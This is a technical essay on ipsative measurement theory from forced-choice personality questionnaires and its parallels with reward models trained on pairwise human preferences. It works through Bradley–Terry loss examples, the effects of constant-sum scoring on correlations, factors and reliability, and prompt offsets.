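# Ipsative measurement theory and reward models trained on pairwise preferences

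## Comparative judgments, reward models and ipsative scores

Psychologists call a person's scores ipsative when they show how that person's traits rank against one another but not the level of any trait. Such scores usually come from forced-choice questionnaires, in which people choose between statements about themselves instead of rating each one. These questionnaires have long been controversial because the obvious way of scoring them makes it impossible to compare one person with another.

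Developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, collect similar data. They show people two answers to the same request and ask which is better. They then use these choices to train a reward model, which assigns a single number to any pair of request and answer. Developers treat this number as a measure of how good the answer is, although the people who compared the answers were never asked to rate either one on its own.

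### Training a reward model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is a method that uses reward models. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides it into three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow requests. Then they collect human preferences and train a reward model on them. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers receive higher rewards.

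Each item of preference data consists of a prompt, the response that a person (the annotator) preferred and the response they rejected. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, take an example from PRISM, a collection of human feedback on many language models. The prompt asks who the president of South Africa is. The model Flan-T5-XXL gave only the name Jacob Zuma. GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change and that the user should check a recent source. The annotator preferred GPT-4's answer.

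The label records only that choice. It doesn't show whether the annotator cared about the correct name, the fuller sentence or the note of caution, or whether the winning answer was excellent or merely better than a wrong one. The choice may also be doubtful, since according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), reasonable annotators may disagree, and some reward a confident tone even when the answer is wrong.

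The reward model is usually a language model with a new last layer. Where the original network ends in predictions about the next word, developers attach a small layer that outputs one number, the reward. Write r(x, y) for the reward of response y to prompt x. To connect rewards with choices, developers assume the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Under this model the probability that a person prefers y to a rival response y′ is

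P(y over y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give a probability of one half, and the further y is ahead, the closer the probability comes to 1. Developers then adjust the network so that the choices people really made become as probable as possible. For each pair they reduce the loss

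loss = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)),

where y⁺ is the preferred response and y⁻ the rejected one.

Suppose a half-trained reward model gives GPT-4's answer a reward of 2.0 and the Flan-T5-XXL answer 0.5. The difference is 1.5, so the model assigns a probability of σ(1.5), about 0.82, to the annotator's actual choice, GPT-4's answer. The loss is −log 0.82, about 0.20. If the annotator had chosen the Flan-T5-XXL answer, the probability of that choice would have been 0.18 and the loss 1.70. A less probable choice also produces a larger correction, because the slope of the loss with respect to the reward difference has a size of one minus the probability of the observed choice. That size is 0.18 if the annotator chooses GPT-4's answer and 0.82 if the annotator chooses the Flan-T5-XXL answer.

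If the rewards were instead 102.0 and 100.5, or −8.0 and −9.5, the difference would still be 1.5, and the probability and loss would not change. Lambert notes that, in general, adding the same constant to every score changes no preference probability. Liu and colleagues say that pairwise data identify only differences in reward. If the reward is a weighted sum of features of the prompt and response, fitting it amounts to a logistic regression on the differences between the two responses' features, and any feature with the same value for both responses cancels. Since annotators compare responses to the same prompt, the added constant can even vary from prompt to prompt, and such a constant is a prompt offset. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* points out that the method needs no absolute reward labels, which is convenient for developers.

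Developers use the reward model to score a language model's responses to many prompts, then adjust the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. They subtract a penalty from the scores for moving too far from the starting model, which limits how far training can exploit the reward model's mistakes.

### Forced-choice questionnaires

Most personality questionnaires have people rate one statement at a time. A forced-choice questionnaire presents a block, a small set of statements, and the respondent has to rank them or choose between them. Test designers hoped, among other things, that this would curb flattering self-descriptions. Brown and Maydeu-Olivares (2012), in *How IRT Can Solve Problems of Ipsative Data in Forced-Choice Questionnaires*, score a block of four statements as follows. (IRT is item response theory, a family of statistical models that link answers to underlying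 traits.)

| Statement | Respondent's mark | Points |
|---|---|---|
| I manage to relax easily | no mark | 1 |
| I am careful over detail | most like me | 2 |
| I enjoy working with others | least like me | 0 |
| I set high personal standards | no mark | 1 |

Each statement belongs to a different trait, and the classical method adds the statement's points to the score for that trait. This respondent's points add up to 1 + 2 + 0 + 1 = 4, as do everyone else's, because respondents decide only which statements get the 2 and the 0. The total is 4 whether a respondent thinks all four statements are perfectly accurate or all four are false. After 20 such blocks, every respondent's trait scores add up to 80.

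Other scoring schemes also produce a constant total. A full ranking of three statements gives them 2, 1 and 0 points, which add up to 3. In some questionnaires, respondents divide 100 points among four statements. Brown, in *Personality Assessment, Forced-Choice*, gives the example of one person who splits the 100 points 40, 0, 10 and 50 and another who splits them 5, 25, 60 and 10.

In Brown's account, the simplest forced-choice task is a block of two statements, and any larger ranking breaks down into pairs. Four statements make six pairs, and the respondent in the table settled five of them with two marks. Only the order between relaxing easily and setting high standards remains unknown. The block therefore holds the same kind of information as five of the comparisons that developers use to train a reward model. Classical ipsative scoring counts points, whereas the Bradley–Terry fit used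 for reward models estimates utilities, the unobserved values that people attach to the options, so that differences between them predict the choices.

### Ipsative and normative scores

The psychologist Raymond Cattell coined the word "ipsative" in 1944 (Abdi, 2022, *Ipsative Data*). It comes from the Latin *ipse*, "he himself". Cattell distinguished three kinds of unit (Clemans, 1966, *An Analytical and Empirical Examination of Some Properties of Ipsative Measures*). An interactive or raw score, such as the number of seconds someone needs for a task, depends on no other score. A normative score depends on how other people did, as when a tester places someone one standard deviation above the average. An ipsative score depends on the same person's scores on other variables.

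For his own work, Clemans used a more mathematical definition from Paul Horst, which calls scores ipsative if they add up to the same constant for every person. Brown and Maydeu-Olivares define the term in the same way. The meaning of "normative" has shifted slightly since Cattell. Brown and Maydeu-Olivares use it for scores that describe a person's absolute standing on a trait and so allow comparisons between respondents. Separate ratings typically produce scores of this kind.

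Clemans shows the difference with ten invented graduate students and four attributes: a qualifying examination, undergraduate grades, a test of general adjustment, and progress through the educational system. He rescales the first three to a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. All ten students are equal on educational progress, so each gets 50. To make the scores ipsative, he adds a constant to each student's four scores, chosen for that student so that the four sum to 100. Here are the scores for two of the ten students.

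| Student and type of score | Examination | Grades | Adjustment | Progress | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student 2, standard | 58 | 67 | 63 | 50 | 238 |
| Student 10, standard | 50 | 39 | 44 | 50 | 183 |
| Student 2, ipsative | 23.5 | 32.5 | 28.5 | 15.5 | 100 |
| Student 10, ipsative | 29.2 | 18.2 | 23.2 | 29.2 | 100 (rounded) |

Student 2 scored higher than student 10 in the examination, 58 to 50. In ipsative scores the order reverses, 23.5 to 29.2, because student 2 did even better on grades and adjustment, while the examination was one of student 10's relative strengths. All ten students had the same score on the last attribute, but student 10 now appears to be far ahead of student 2. Comparisons within each row are still valid. Grades are still student 2's best result and progress the lowest, by the same margins as before.

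### Level, spread and shape

Psychologists have names for what the conversion removes and what it keeps. Budescu (1980), in *Some New Measures of Profile Dissimilarity*, credits Cattell with the proposal, made in 1949, to split a profile (one person's set of scores) into level, scatter and shape. Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser worked the idea out in 1953. Barrett (2003), in *Person-Target Profiling*, gives their definitions as formulas. For n scores x₁ to xₙ with average x̄,

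level = x̄

spread = √Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²

shape of score i = (xᵢ − x̄)/spread.

Each score is therefore the level plus the spread times the shape. Cronbach and Gleser called level and spread "elevation" and "scatter". Psychologists still use these terms, as Carlier, Karch and colleagues (2024) do in *A Comparison of Measures for Assessing Profile Similarity in Dyads*. Many researchers measure spread by the standard deviation, which differs from the formula above only by a factor of √n. Budescu treats shape as just the rank order of the scores, which is what a person supplies when ranking statements.

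Two profiles can agree in one of these respects and differ in the others. Ding (2001), in *Profile Analysis*, plots the average scores of men and women on six scales of a vocational interest test. The levels are almost equal, at 49.41 for men and 48.91 for women. The spread is much larger for women, with a standard deviation of 3.43 compared with 1.33 for men. The shapes also differ, because men score highest on the scale for practical and physical work and women score highest on the artistic scale.

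Cronbach and Gleser also proposed distances between profiles that remove the parts in turn, as *An Investigation of Five Types of Personality Trait Continuity* describes. D² compares raw scores and so reflects all three parts. For D′², researchers first centre each profile by subtracting its own average, which removes the level. For D″², they standardise each profile, which removes the spread too. *Four types of change and self‐other agreement on change in personality traits* applied such distances to students' profiles on five broad traits during their college years. By the students' own reports, about half of them changed notably, whether or not the researchers removed the level. When the researchers also removed the spread, the figure fell to 35%, so a good part of the change was in how far apart a student's traits were. With ten narrower traits, the choice of distance made almost no difference.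 The effect of removing a part evidently depends on the data.

Clemans centres each student's scores by subtracting the student's level, then adds 25 to every result. Student 2's level changes from 59.5 to 25 and student 10's from 45.75 to 25, while the spread and shape of each student's scores stay the same. Clemans had the original scores and could go back to them, but respondents to a forced-choice questionnaire never report their level. Brown and Maydeu-Olivares argue that a suitable model can still infer it from their choices.

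### From questionnaires to reward models

In an example from Abdi, two people rank three occupations in the same order, though one would be happy in any of them and the other dreads all three. Much the same thing can happen in preference data. Suppose both responses to one prompt are excellent and both responses to another are harmful. If an annotator marks one response in each pair as better, the two labels look the same. This raises the question of whether a reward model trained on such labels would give the better of two harmful responses the same reward as a good one.

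This parallel is an inference from how the two kinds of data arise. Research on reward models does not appear to refer to ipsative theory by name. The two literatures come closest in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (2026), where language models fill in personality questionnaires. The paper notes that counting the models' forced choices gives constant-sum scores, which do not support comparisons between respondents, and it fits an item response model instead. The language model in that study is the respondent, unlike a reward model, which assigns the scores.

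There is also good reason to doubt that the parallel is complete. Brown and Maydeu-Olivares blame the problems with ipsative data on scoring that treats relative rankings as absolute ratings. Developers of reward models fit a model of choice instead of counting points, which is closer to what Brown and Maydeu-Olivares recommend than to what they criticise, and the Bradley–Terry loss does not force rewards to add up to a constant. Still, a better model can use only the information in the choices, and under Bradley–Terry a choice between two responses gives no information about the level they share. Reward models should therefore avoid any known problems of ipsative scores that come from counting points, but share any that come from relative judgment itself.

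## What constant-sum scoring does to levels, correlations, factors and reliability

Most of the classical objections to ipsative scores follow from one fact alone, that every person's scores add up to the same total. The size of that total doesn't affect correlations, so it is simplest to work with centred scores, which add up to zero. If a person's scores on k traits are x₁ to xₖ, with mean x̄, the centred scores are yᵢ = xᵢ − x̄.

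### Levels

Suppose two people have scores of (9, 8, 7) and (3, 2, 1) on the same three traits. Subtracting their averages, 8 and 2, gives both people the centred profile (1, 0, −1). The centred scores no longer show that the first person is six points higher on every trait.

Psychologists knew this before they had the word "ipsative". Allport and Vernon's 1931 manual for A Study of Values, a test that ranks six kinds of values, warns in a passage quoted by Clemans that the highest value of an apathetic person may be weaker than the lowest value of someone who cares strongly about everything. Brown and Maydeu-Olivares recount a similar example from Hicks (1970). A group of scientists may get a low average on an aesthetic scale simply because their theoretical scores are so high, even if they care about beauty as much as other people do.

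A person's ipsative score on one trait also depends on which other traits are in the questionnaire. Clemans's ten invented graduate students all had the same score on educational progress, yet after centring it was the most variable of their four attributes, with a standard deviation of 7.29 against 3.65 for the next. Centring subtracted each student's overall level from that same score, so weaker students seemed to have made more progress. When Clemans left this attribute out and centred the other three again, the order of the students on those three changed. The old and new ipsative scores correlated only 0.71, 0.68 and 0.34.

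Ipsative scores also depend on the units of the original scores. Clemans doubled the spread of the students' grades and halved the spread of their adjustment scores before centring. The resulting adjustment scores correlated −0.57 with the ones he had obtained from equal spreads. A researcher who starts from ratings can equalise the spreads first, but the designer of a forced-choice test never sees the scores behind the choices. Clemans proves that rescaling the ipsative scores afterwards cannot correct for unequal spreads.

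### Correlations between traits

A person's centred scores always add up to zero, and a quantity that is zero for everyone has no covariance with anything. The covariance of any one centred score yᵢ with the sum of all of them is therefore zero. Written out, that covariance is

var(yᵢ) + Σⱼ≠ᵢ cov(yᵢ, yⱼ) = 0.

The left-hand side is one row of the covariance matrix, the table with each trait's variance on the diagonal and its covariances with the other traits beside it. Every row adds up to zero. Since the variance is positive, the k − 1 covariances in the row must add up to a negative number of the same size. If all scales have the same variance v, the average covariance is −v/(k − 1), and dividing by v gives

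average correlation = −1/(k − 1).

With three scales, the average correlation between them is −0.5, and with thirty it is about −0.03. The formula doesn't include the true correlations between the traits. Dunlap and Cornwell (1994), in *Factor-Analysis of Ipsative Measures*, derive the same value.

If all the traits truly correlate to the same degree a, then every single ipsative correlation equals −1/(k − 1), as Clemans proves. Three traits with a variance of 1 are enough to see why. The variance of their average is (1 + 2a)/3, which is also each trait's covariance with the average. Centring therefore leaves

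var(y₁) = 1 − (1 + 2a)/3 = 2(1 − a)/3

cov(y₁, y₂) = a − (1 + 2a)/3 = −(1 − a)/3.

Suppose three traits each have variance 1 and every pair has the same correlation a, with a below 1. Subtracting each person's mean across the three traits makes the scores sum to zero. Each score then has variance 2(1 − a)/3, and each pair has covariance −(1 − a)/3. Dividing the covariance by the variance gives a correlation of −1/2, because 1 − a cancels. Three traits that correlate 0.8 with one another therefore produce the same correlation table as three unrelated traits, with −0.5 in every off-diagonal cell.

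When the true correlations differ from pair to pair, ipsative scoring preserves some of the differences. For standardised scores, Clemans's general formula subtracts the row and column averages from each true correlation, then adds the average of the whole table. Two traits can keep a positive ipsative correlation only if they are more closely related than their other correlations would suggest.

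Clemans applied the formula to six test scores from 129 students at the University of Washington. Fourteen of the fifteen original correlations were positive, but eleven were negative after centring. The correlation between mathematics and vocabulary fell from 0.34 to −0.44. The highest original correlation, between mathematics and quantitative reasoning, fell from 0.60 to 0.03.

Researchers had long noticed that roughly two thirds of the correlations in ipsative data are negative. Clemans derived an approximate rule that predicts this share from only the number of scales and how widely the correlations vary. For the fifteen scales of the Edwards Personal Preference Schedule, a forced-choice personality test, the rule predicts 68 negative correlations out of 105, exactly the number reported in the test's manual. These negative correlations mostly reflect the scoring rather than conflicts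 between the needs the test measures.

### Correlations with an outside criterion

Employers and universities usually want to know how well traits predict something else, such as job performance or grades. Call this criterion c. The covariance of a centred score with it is

cov(yᵢ, c) = cov(xᵢ, c) − cov(x̄, c),

and the last term is just the average of the traits' own covariances with c. Centring subtracts that average from each of them, so the results must add up to zero.

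Suppose three traits have covariances of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 with job performance. Centring subtracts their average, 0.3, from each, leaving 0.2, 0 and −0.2. All three traits go with better performance, but the second now looks irrelevant and the third looks harmful. The −0.2 is correct for relative scores, but it would be a mistake to read it as a fact about the third trait itself. People who score high on that trait relative to the others do perform worse on average, because they tend to be weaker on traits more strongly related to performance.

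The Washington students' grades show the same effect. Mathematics scores correlated 0.309 with the students' two-year grade average before centring and −0.024 after. The correlation for mechanical knowledge fell from −0.018 to −0.369.

Combining the scores doesn't undo the loss. The multiple correlation R is the correlation between a criterion and the best weighted sum of the predictors. For the six original tests it was 0.591, and for the six ipsative scores 0.470, so the share of variation in grades that the tests could predict fell from 35% to 22%. The social studies test alone, at 0.529, predicted grades better than all six ipsative scores together. Clemans gives the general relation for standardised scores as

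R²(ipsative) = R² − (Σβᵢ)²/S,

where the βᵢ are the weights in the best prediction from the original scores and S is the sum of all the entries in the inverse of their correlation matrix. The loss disappears only when the weights add up to zero. In that case, adding ten points to all of a person's scores wouldn't change the prediction, so the level was never any use for predicting this criterion.

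### Lost rank and contrast factors

Anyone who knows k − 1 of a person's ipsative scores can work out the last one from the total. The k × k covariance matrix therefore has a rank of at most k − 1, so it lacks the inverse that ordinary regression formulas need. Clemans's remedy is to leave out one scale, and he proves that the choice of scale doesn't affect the predictions. Suppose a researcher selects candidates for the ministry with A Study of Values and finds that the religious scale predicts success best. The researcher could delete that scale and predict exactly as well from the other five. In the student data, the multiple correlation stayed at 0.470 whichever score Clemans removed.

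Ipsative data pose a deeper problem for factor analysis, which models the correlations among many scales using a few underlying factors. The standard model also gives each scale some independent variance, which means the total must vary from person to person, but an ipsative total is the same for everyone. The maximum-likelihood version estimates the factors that make the observed data most probable. One step takes the logarithm of the determinant of the observed covariance matrix, which is undefined for ipsative data because the determinant is zero. Leaving out one scale makes the calculation possible again, but the correlations among the others are as distorted as before.

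Principal components analysis has no such obstacle, so researchers can run it on ipsative scores and get results that look normal. It finds the weighted sums of the scales that vary most between people. For three standardised traits that all correlate 0.5, the largest component gives every trait the same weight and accounts for two thirds of the total variance. It is simply the level. Centring deletes it completely. In every component that remains, the weights must add up to zero, so some traits get positive weights and others negative ones. (If the analyst standardises the ipsative scores first, the weights no longer have to add up to zero exactly, but each component still needs both signs.)

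Each component is therefore a contrast between traits, whatever the traits are. Dunlap and Cornwell find that ipsativity alone produces k − 1 of these "bipolar" factors, and they advise against factor-analyzing data known to be ipsative. In an example from Abdi, six raters judge five stimuli. When the data are treated as ipsative, the main dimension separates the two raters who prefer stimuli A and D from the four who prefer B, C and E, and the analysis leads to a very different conclusion than when the data are not treated as ipsative.

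Removing each person's level removes more of the variance when the traits are more positively correlated. In the Washington data, the variances of the six centred scores add up to 3.30 instead of 6, so centring removed 45% of the total. The result closely matched what remains after extracting the first general factor from the original scores. Clemans concluded that factoring such data would hardly ever yield anything psychologically meaningful.

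Chan (2003), in *Analyzing Ipsative Data in Psychological Research*, agrees that ordinary methods mislead but is more optimistic, reporting examples in which methods designed for ipsative data recovered the factor structure of the original scores. These methods must get some of their information from the researcher's assumed factor model, since very different true correlations can produce the same ipsative table. Consistent with this, *Factor analysis of ipsative data*, a simulation study, recommends particular caution when the assumed model may have too few factors.

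### Reliability

A test's reliability is the share of the variance in its scores that comes from real differences between people and not from random error. Psychologists often estimate it with coefficient alpha. For a scale of n statements,

α = n/(n − 1) × (1 − sum of the statements' variances / variance of the scale total).

If people who score high on one statement also score high on the others, the variance of the total is much larger than the sum of the statements' variances, and alpha is close to 1. If the statements are uncorrelated, alpha is about 0.

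Brown and Maydeu-Olivares explain that counting forced choices violates the assumptions behind this formula. Alpha assumes that more points on a statement always indicate more of the trait. In a forced-choice block, a fairly sociable person may rank "I enjoy working with others" first when the other statements describe them less well, and rank a similar statement last when the others describe them better. Both answers are accurate, but one earns two points and the other none, and the difference counts as inconsistency in alpha. Alpha also assumes that errors on different statements are independent. In a block, a respondent who misreads one statement and ranks it too high pushes another one down. Meade (2004), in *Psychometric problems and issues involved with creating and using ipsative measures*, lists such dependence between items as a complication of forced-choice data in addition to the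 constant total.

Authors disagree about whether reliability estimates for ipsative scores are too low or too high. According to Brown and Maydeu-Olivares, Baron argued in 1996 that alpha is too low for questionnaires with many scales, whereas Johnson, Wood and Blinkhorn argued in 1988 that ipsative reliabilities are too high. Both could be right about different tests. With many scales, the statements for one trait are compared with different alternatives in each block, so the trait's points vary from block to block even if the respondent is perfectly consistent.

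In a test with only two traits, where every block pairs a sociable statement with a careful one, the sociability score measures how much more sociable than careful a person is. People's answers may be very consistent across blocks, which would bring alpha close to 1. But if the two traits are unrelated and equally variable, only half of the variance in the difference comes from sociability. Alpha would then be high even though the score measures sociability poorly.

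A fall in alpha doesn't always mean that information about the trait has been lost. *Psychometric Properties of the Independent and Interdependent Self-Construal Questionnaire* reports alphas for Czech respondents' ratings before and after making the ratings ipsative. Alpha fell on all seven scales of one questionnaire, with the smallest drop from 0.697 to 0.634 and the largest from 0.670 to 0.265. The study suggests that response bias may have influenced the original ratings. Someone who agrees with every item looks consistent, and centring removes that consistency along with the person's real level.

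### The dispute over comparing people

Hicks, Johnson and colleagues, and Closs (1996) concluded that ipsative scores can't support comparisons between people. Others thought the problem was exaggerated. Saville and Willson (1991) wrote that researchers can soundly factor ipsative scales and treat them as equally valid alternatives to normative ones. Cornwell and Dunlap disputed this in *On the Questionable Soundness of Factoring Ipsative Data* (1994), using theoretical and real data.

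Baron (1996), in *Strengths and Limitations of Ipsative Measurement*, accepts that standard analyses are inappropriate when a test has few scales or when the scales correlate strongly and positively, but defends ipsative data from about thirty scales with low average correlations. Baron argues that with so many largely independent traits, hardly anyone is high or low on all of them, so people's levels are nearly equal and removing the level distorts few profiles.

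We can check this argument with a formula from Clemans. If every pair of k standardised traits has correlation a, the correlation between a trait score and its centred version is √((k − 1)(1 − a)/k). The formula gives the following values.

| Number of scales | Unrelated traits (a = 0) | a = 0.3 | a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| 30 | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.70 |

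For thirty unrelated traits, Baron is right. If the scores are normally distributed, a correlation of 0.98 between raw and centred scores means that centring reverses the order of only about 6% of pairs of people on any one trait. But low correlations between the traits matter at least as much as the number of scales. With thirty traits that correlate 0.3, centring reverses about 19% of pairs, roughly the same as with three unrelated traits. Adding more scales would hardly help, since even an infinite number would only raise the correlation between raw and centred scores to √(1 − a), or 0.84.

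The same condition applies to Baron's point that an average correlation of −0.03 leaves room for both positive and negative correlations between scales. The point is correct, but the ipsative average is close to the true average only if the true average is close to zero. If thirty traits all correlate 0.3, their ipsative correlations are all −0.03.

These figures describe perfect scores that someone has centred. Counting points from real choices adds error of its own. Hontangas, Leenen and colleagues (2016), in *Traditional scores versus IRT estimates on forced-choice tests*, simulated 5,000 respondents on tests of four traits and compared the point counts with the true trait scores. They report average correlations of 0.72 for unrelated traits and 0.52 for traits that correlate 0.5, where Clemans's formula would allow 0.87 and 0.61. (The two reported figures average 0.62, which is the overall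 result of an earlier simulation by the same group, while the overall result of this one was 0.71. They may therefore belong to the earlier study, which assumed a different response process.)

The simulated scores were better when some blocks mixed positive statements with negative ones, for which agreement indicates less of a trait. The average correlation was 0.80, compared with 0.67 when all statements were positive. Under that study's scoring rules, negative statements also allow the total to vary from person to person.

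Real questionnaires provide evidence for both sides. The OPQ32i, a workplace personality test with 32 scales, is close to Baron's ideal case. Brown, who worked for the test's publisher, notes in *How Item Response Theory can solve problems of ipsative data* that its scores correlated highly with those of a version that used ratings, though test theorists never stopped criticising it. Clemans, whose proofs are the critics' strongest arguments, also reports a result that favours forced choice. Wright wrote rating scales for the traits in the Edwards test, and Talbott found that the forced-choice test predicted eight of ten criteria better than the ratings did. Clemans proved that centring a given set of scores almost always loses predictive information, but this doesn't guarantee that a separate set of ratings will measure the same traits equally well.

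Meade studied job applicants who answered in both rating and forced-choice formats. The ratings, the forced choices and a set of ipsatised scores produced very different correlations and would have led to very different hiring decisions, so an employer can't swap ratings for forced choices. The disagreement between the two doesn't show which is closer to the truth, because applicants have a reason to flatter themselves and ratings make that easier.

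Forced-choice tests can be judged by how well they predict job performance. Salgado, Anderson and Tauriz (2015), in *The validity of ipsative and quasi-ipsative forced-choice personality inventories*, combined studies from many occupations and found that quasi-ipsative tests, whose totals can vary somewhat, predicted performance substantially better than fully ipsative ones. This supports the critics' view that the constant total does practical harm, but it also counts against rejecting forced choice altogether.

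*It's All Relative* (Chawota, Speer and colleagues, 2026) examined 49 samples with matched forced-choice and rating measures. The correlations between traits were meaningfully lower in the forced-choice data, as the theory predicts, but most of the forced-choice measures were only partially ipsative. Adding up points produced more ipsativity than item response scoring did, and even item response scoring didn't remove it fully unless some blocks contained statements of unequal desirability.

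Test designers usually try to avoid such blocks because applicants can pick the more flattering statement. Chawota and colleagues found that the more ipsative tests had lower construct validity (they measured the intended traits less well), but their average scores shifted less when people faked.

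## What plays the part of respondent, item and trait in preference data

A preference label involves a prompt, two responses, an annotator and whatever qualities made one response better, so it can be matched to a forced-choice questionnaire in several ways. Ipsative scoring removes the overall level of whatever is treated as the respondent, and losing a prompt's level causes different problems from losing an annotator's.

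### The prompt as respondent

Clemans worked with people's scores, but he defined the "entity" whose scores add up to a constant as any organism or thing with measurable attributes. A prompt can therefore be the entity, with its responses as the items and their rewards as the scores. Annotators compare responses to the same prompt, much as a respondent compares the statements in a block. The comparisons don't show the prompt's level, which is the average quality of its responses.

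*Helping or Herding?* (2023) notes that every prompt can have its own offset. If a dataset has 10,000 prompts with two responses each, the labels provide evidence about 10,000 differences between 20,000 rewards, so 10,000 prompt offsets remain undetermined. In the usual Bradley–Terry problem, such as the one in *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026), any two items from a fixed set can be compared, like players in a tournament. Only one constant is then undetermined for the whole set, and making the scores add up to zero settles it.

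If the prompt is the respondent, a reward model should be able to rank the responses to one prompt, but the labels don't directly support ranking responses to different prompts against each other. We shouldn't expect the distorted correlations between traits that ipsative questionnaires produce. Those correlations compare two columns of a table, and Clemans's table of students has a column for each attribute. Preference data have no such columns, because the second response to one prompt usually has nothing in common with the second response to another.

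Researchers can create columns by running the same language models on every prompt. Suppose they centre the rewards of four models within each prompt and then correlate the centred rewards across prompts. If each model's centred rewards have equal variance, the correlations will average −1/3. With two models, the correlation will be exactly −1, even if both do well on the same prompts and badly on the others.

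### The annotator as respondent

Annotators are the most literal counterpart to questionnaire respondents because they are people making choices. Their choices show which responses they prefer but not how much they like any of them. In Abdi's table of six raters, for instance, the first rates every stimulus five points higher than the sixth does, but choices between pairs of stimuli would not show this difference.

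Psychologists normally want to measure the person making the choices. In *Item response modeling of paired comparison and ranking data*, Maydeu-Olivares and Brown explain that the same kind of model can either place the compared items on a scale or measure the people who compare them. Reward modelling usually scores the items, which are the responses, and developers treat disagreement between annotators mostly as noise.

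*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) sets out the assumptions behind this practice: people have preferences over the responses, the labelling task captures them, and combining the labels recovers the true signal when annotators disagree. The paper argues that these assumptions hold to varying degrees, and that some labels reflect no underlying preference. An annotator who has to pick one of two responses produces a label even without preferring either.

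If annotators are the respondents, the problem is comparing them with each other. For example, choices alone can't show which of two users is more satisfied with a chatbot. Pooling labels from many annotators doesn't require that comparison, because adding a constant to all of one person's utilities doesn't change their choices. But pooling does raise other problems, such as differences in how consistently people choose.

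### Qualities as scales

We can also treat qualities such as helpfulness and safety as the traits, each with its own scale, and each response as the entity scored on them. In *ENCORE* (2025), a reward model has a separate output for each of several safety rules and takes a weighted sum of these outputs. The Bradley–Terry loss uses the difference between two responses' sums. The outputs for one response don't have to add up to a constant, so a response can score high on every rule.

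If developers require the weights to add up to one, safety can gain weight only if another quality loses it. If each annotator also has a separate set of weights, the weights will tend to correlate negatively across annotators, for the same reason that ipsative scales do. An annotator who cares a great deal about every quality can end up with the same weights as one who cares little about any of them. If developers use a single set of weights for everyone, the weights don't vary across annotators, so there is nothing to correlate.

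### Where the analogy breaks down

In a forced-choice block, a respondent who gives the top mark to "I am careful over detail" can't also give it to "I enjoy working with others". Annotators compare whole responses, so they don't have to choose between qualities in this way. In the question about the South African president, GPT-4's answer was more accurate, fuller and more cautious than the other answer. The classical result that trait covariances add up to zero therefore doesn't apply to ordinary preference labels, though it would if annotators had to say which quality a response showed most.

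The items also differ. All respondents to a questionnaire see the same statements, so a psychologist with 500 respondents has 500 rankings of each block and can learn which statements are popular with everyone and how strongly each one depends on its trait. In preference data, a model's response usually belongs to a single prompt, and a pair of responses may have only one label. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim et al., 2025) notes that developers therefore estimate the parameters of a function that scores any response, not a separate utility for each item. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) calls this Bradley–Terry regression and develops a separate theory for it.

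With a single label per pair, a model with a free utility for every response could keep improving its fit by increasing the winner's lead. Kaufmann and colleagues explain that neural networks tend to avoid this because they give similar responses similar rewards. This also lets a reward model apply what it learned from one prompt to another. But if annotators compare poems only with poems and code only with code, the labels provide no basis for comparing a poem with a piece of code, even though the reward model will give both of them numbers that look comparable.

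Finally, developers fit reward models instead of counting wins. If a researcher counted wins across all six pairs of four responses, the scores for every prompt would add up to six. Fitted rewards might add up to 2.5 for one prompt and −7 for another.

A fitted model can also preserve some information about spread that a ranking discards. In simulations where Kaufmann and colleagues knew the true utilities, ordinary Bradley–Terry models learned something about the size of the differences in utility as well as their direction.

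Brown (2016), in *Item Response Models for Forced-Choice Questionnaires*, shows that a model fitted to forced-choice questionnaire responses generally identifies the zero point of the trait scales. But that result concerns people who answer a designed set of statements, and it doesn't automatically give prompts a zero point.

### Classifying rewards, rankings and weights

In *The Covariance Structure Analysis of Ipsative Data*, Wai Chan and Peter Bentler (1993) divide ipsative data into additive and multiplicative types, according to how the constant total arises. Additive data result from centring (Ximénez Gómez and Calderón Carvajal, 2012, *El análisis factorial de datos ipsativos*).

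Multiplicative data are shares of a fixed total. In an example from Brown's *Thurstonian Scaling of Compositional Questionnaire Data* (2016), a respondent gives "dependable" 50 of 100 points and "calm" 10. The ratio shows that "dependable" has five times the value of "calm" for this person, but doubling the value of every adjective would leave the points unchanged.

Chan and Bentler (1998), in *Covariance Structure Analysis of Ordinal Ipsative Data*, add an ordinal type for rankings.

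Meade draws a different distinction, between forced-choice data and other ipsative data, such as ratings that a researcher centres afterwards. Forced-choice data have an added dependence between items within a block, and they lack the original scores that a researcher can go back to with centred ratings.

Neither classification was made for reward models, but the definitions can be applied to them as follows.

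| Scores | Constant sum | Chan and Bentler's type | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw Bradley–Terry rewards | None | None | Model fitted to forced choices |
| Rewards centred within a prompt | Zero for each prompt | Additive | Centred after scoring |
| Full rankings of four responses to a prompt | The same for each prompt | Ordinal | Forced choice |
| Attribute weights that sum to one | One for each set of weights | Multiplicative | Rescaled afterwards, or forced if annotators divide points |

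Raw rewards don't meet the definition of ipsative scores, because the sum of the rewards for a prompt's responses can vary from prompt to prompt. But that sum isn't evidence of the prompt's level, since any other sum would fit the preference labels equally well.

Centred rewards are common in practice. *Regularized Score Centering* (2026) describes a training method that samples at least two responses to a prompt and centres their rewards. Developers can also build approximate centring into the reward model itself. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) uses the loss

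loss = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)) + λ(r(x, y⁺) + r(x, y⁻))²,

where λ sets the strength of the second term, a penalty that grows as the sum of the two rewards moves away from zero. For rewards of 2.0 and 0.5, the sum is 2.5 and its square 6.25. Shifting the rewards to 0.75 and −0.75 removes the penalty and keeps the difference at 1.5. The penalty treats a pair of excellent responses and a pair of harmful ones alike, pulling the average of each pair towards zero.

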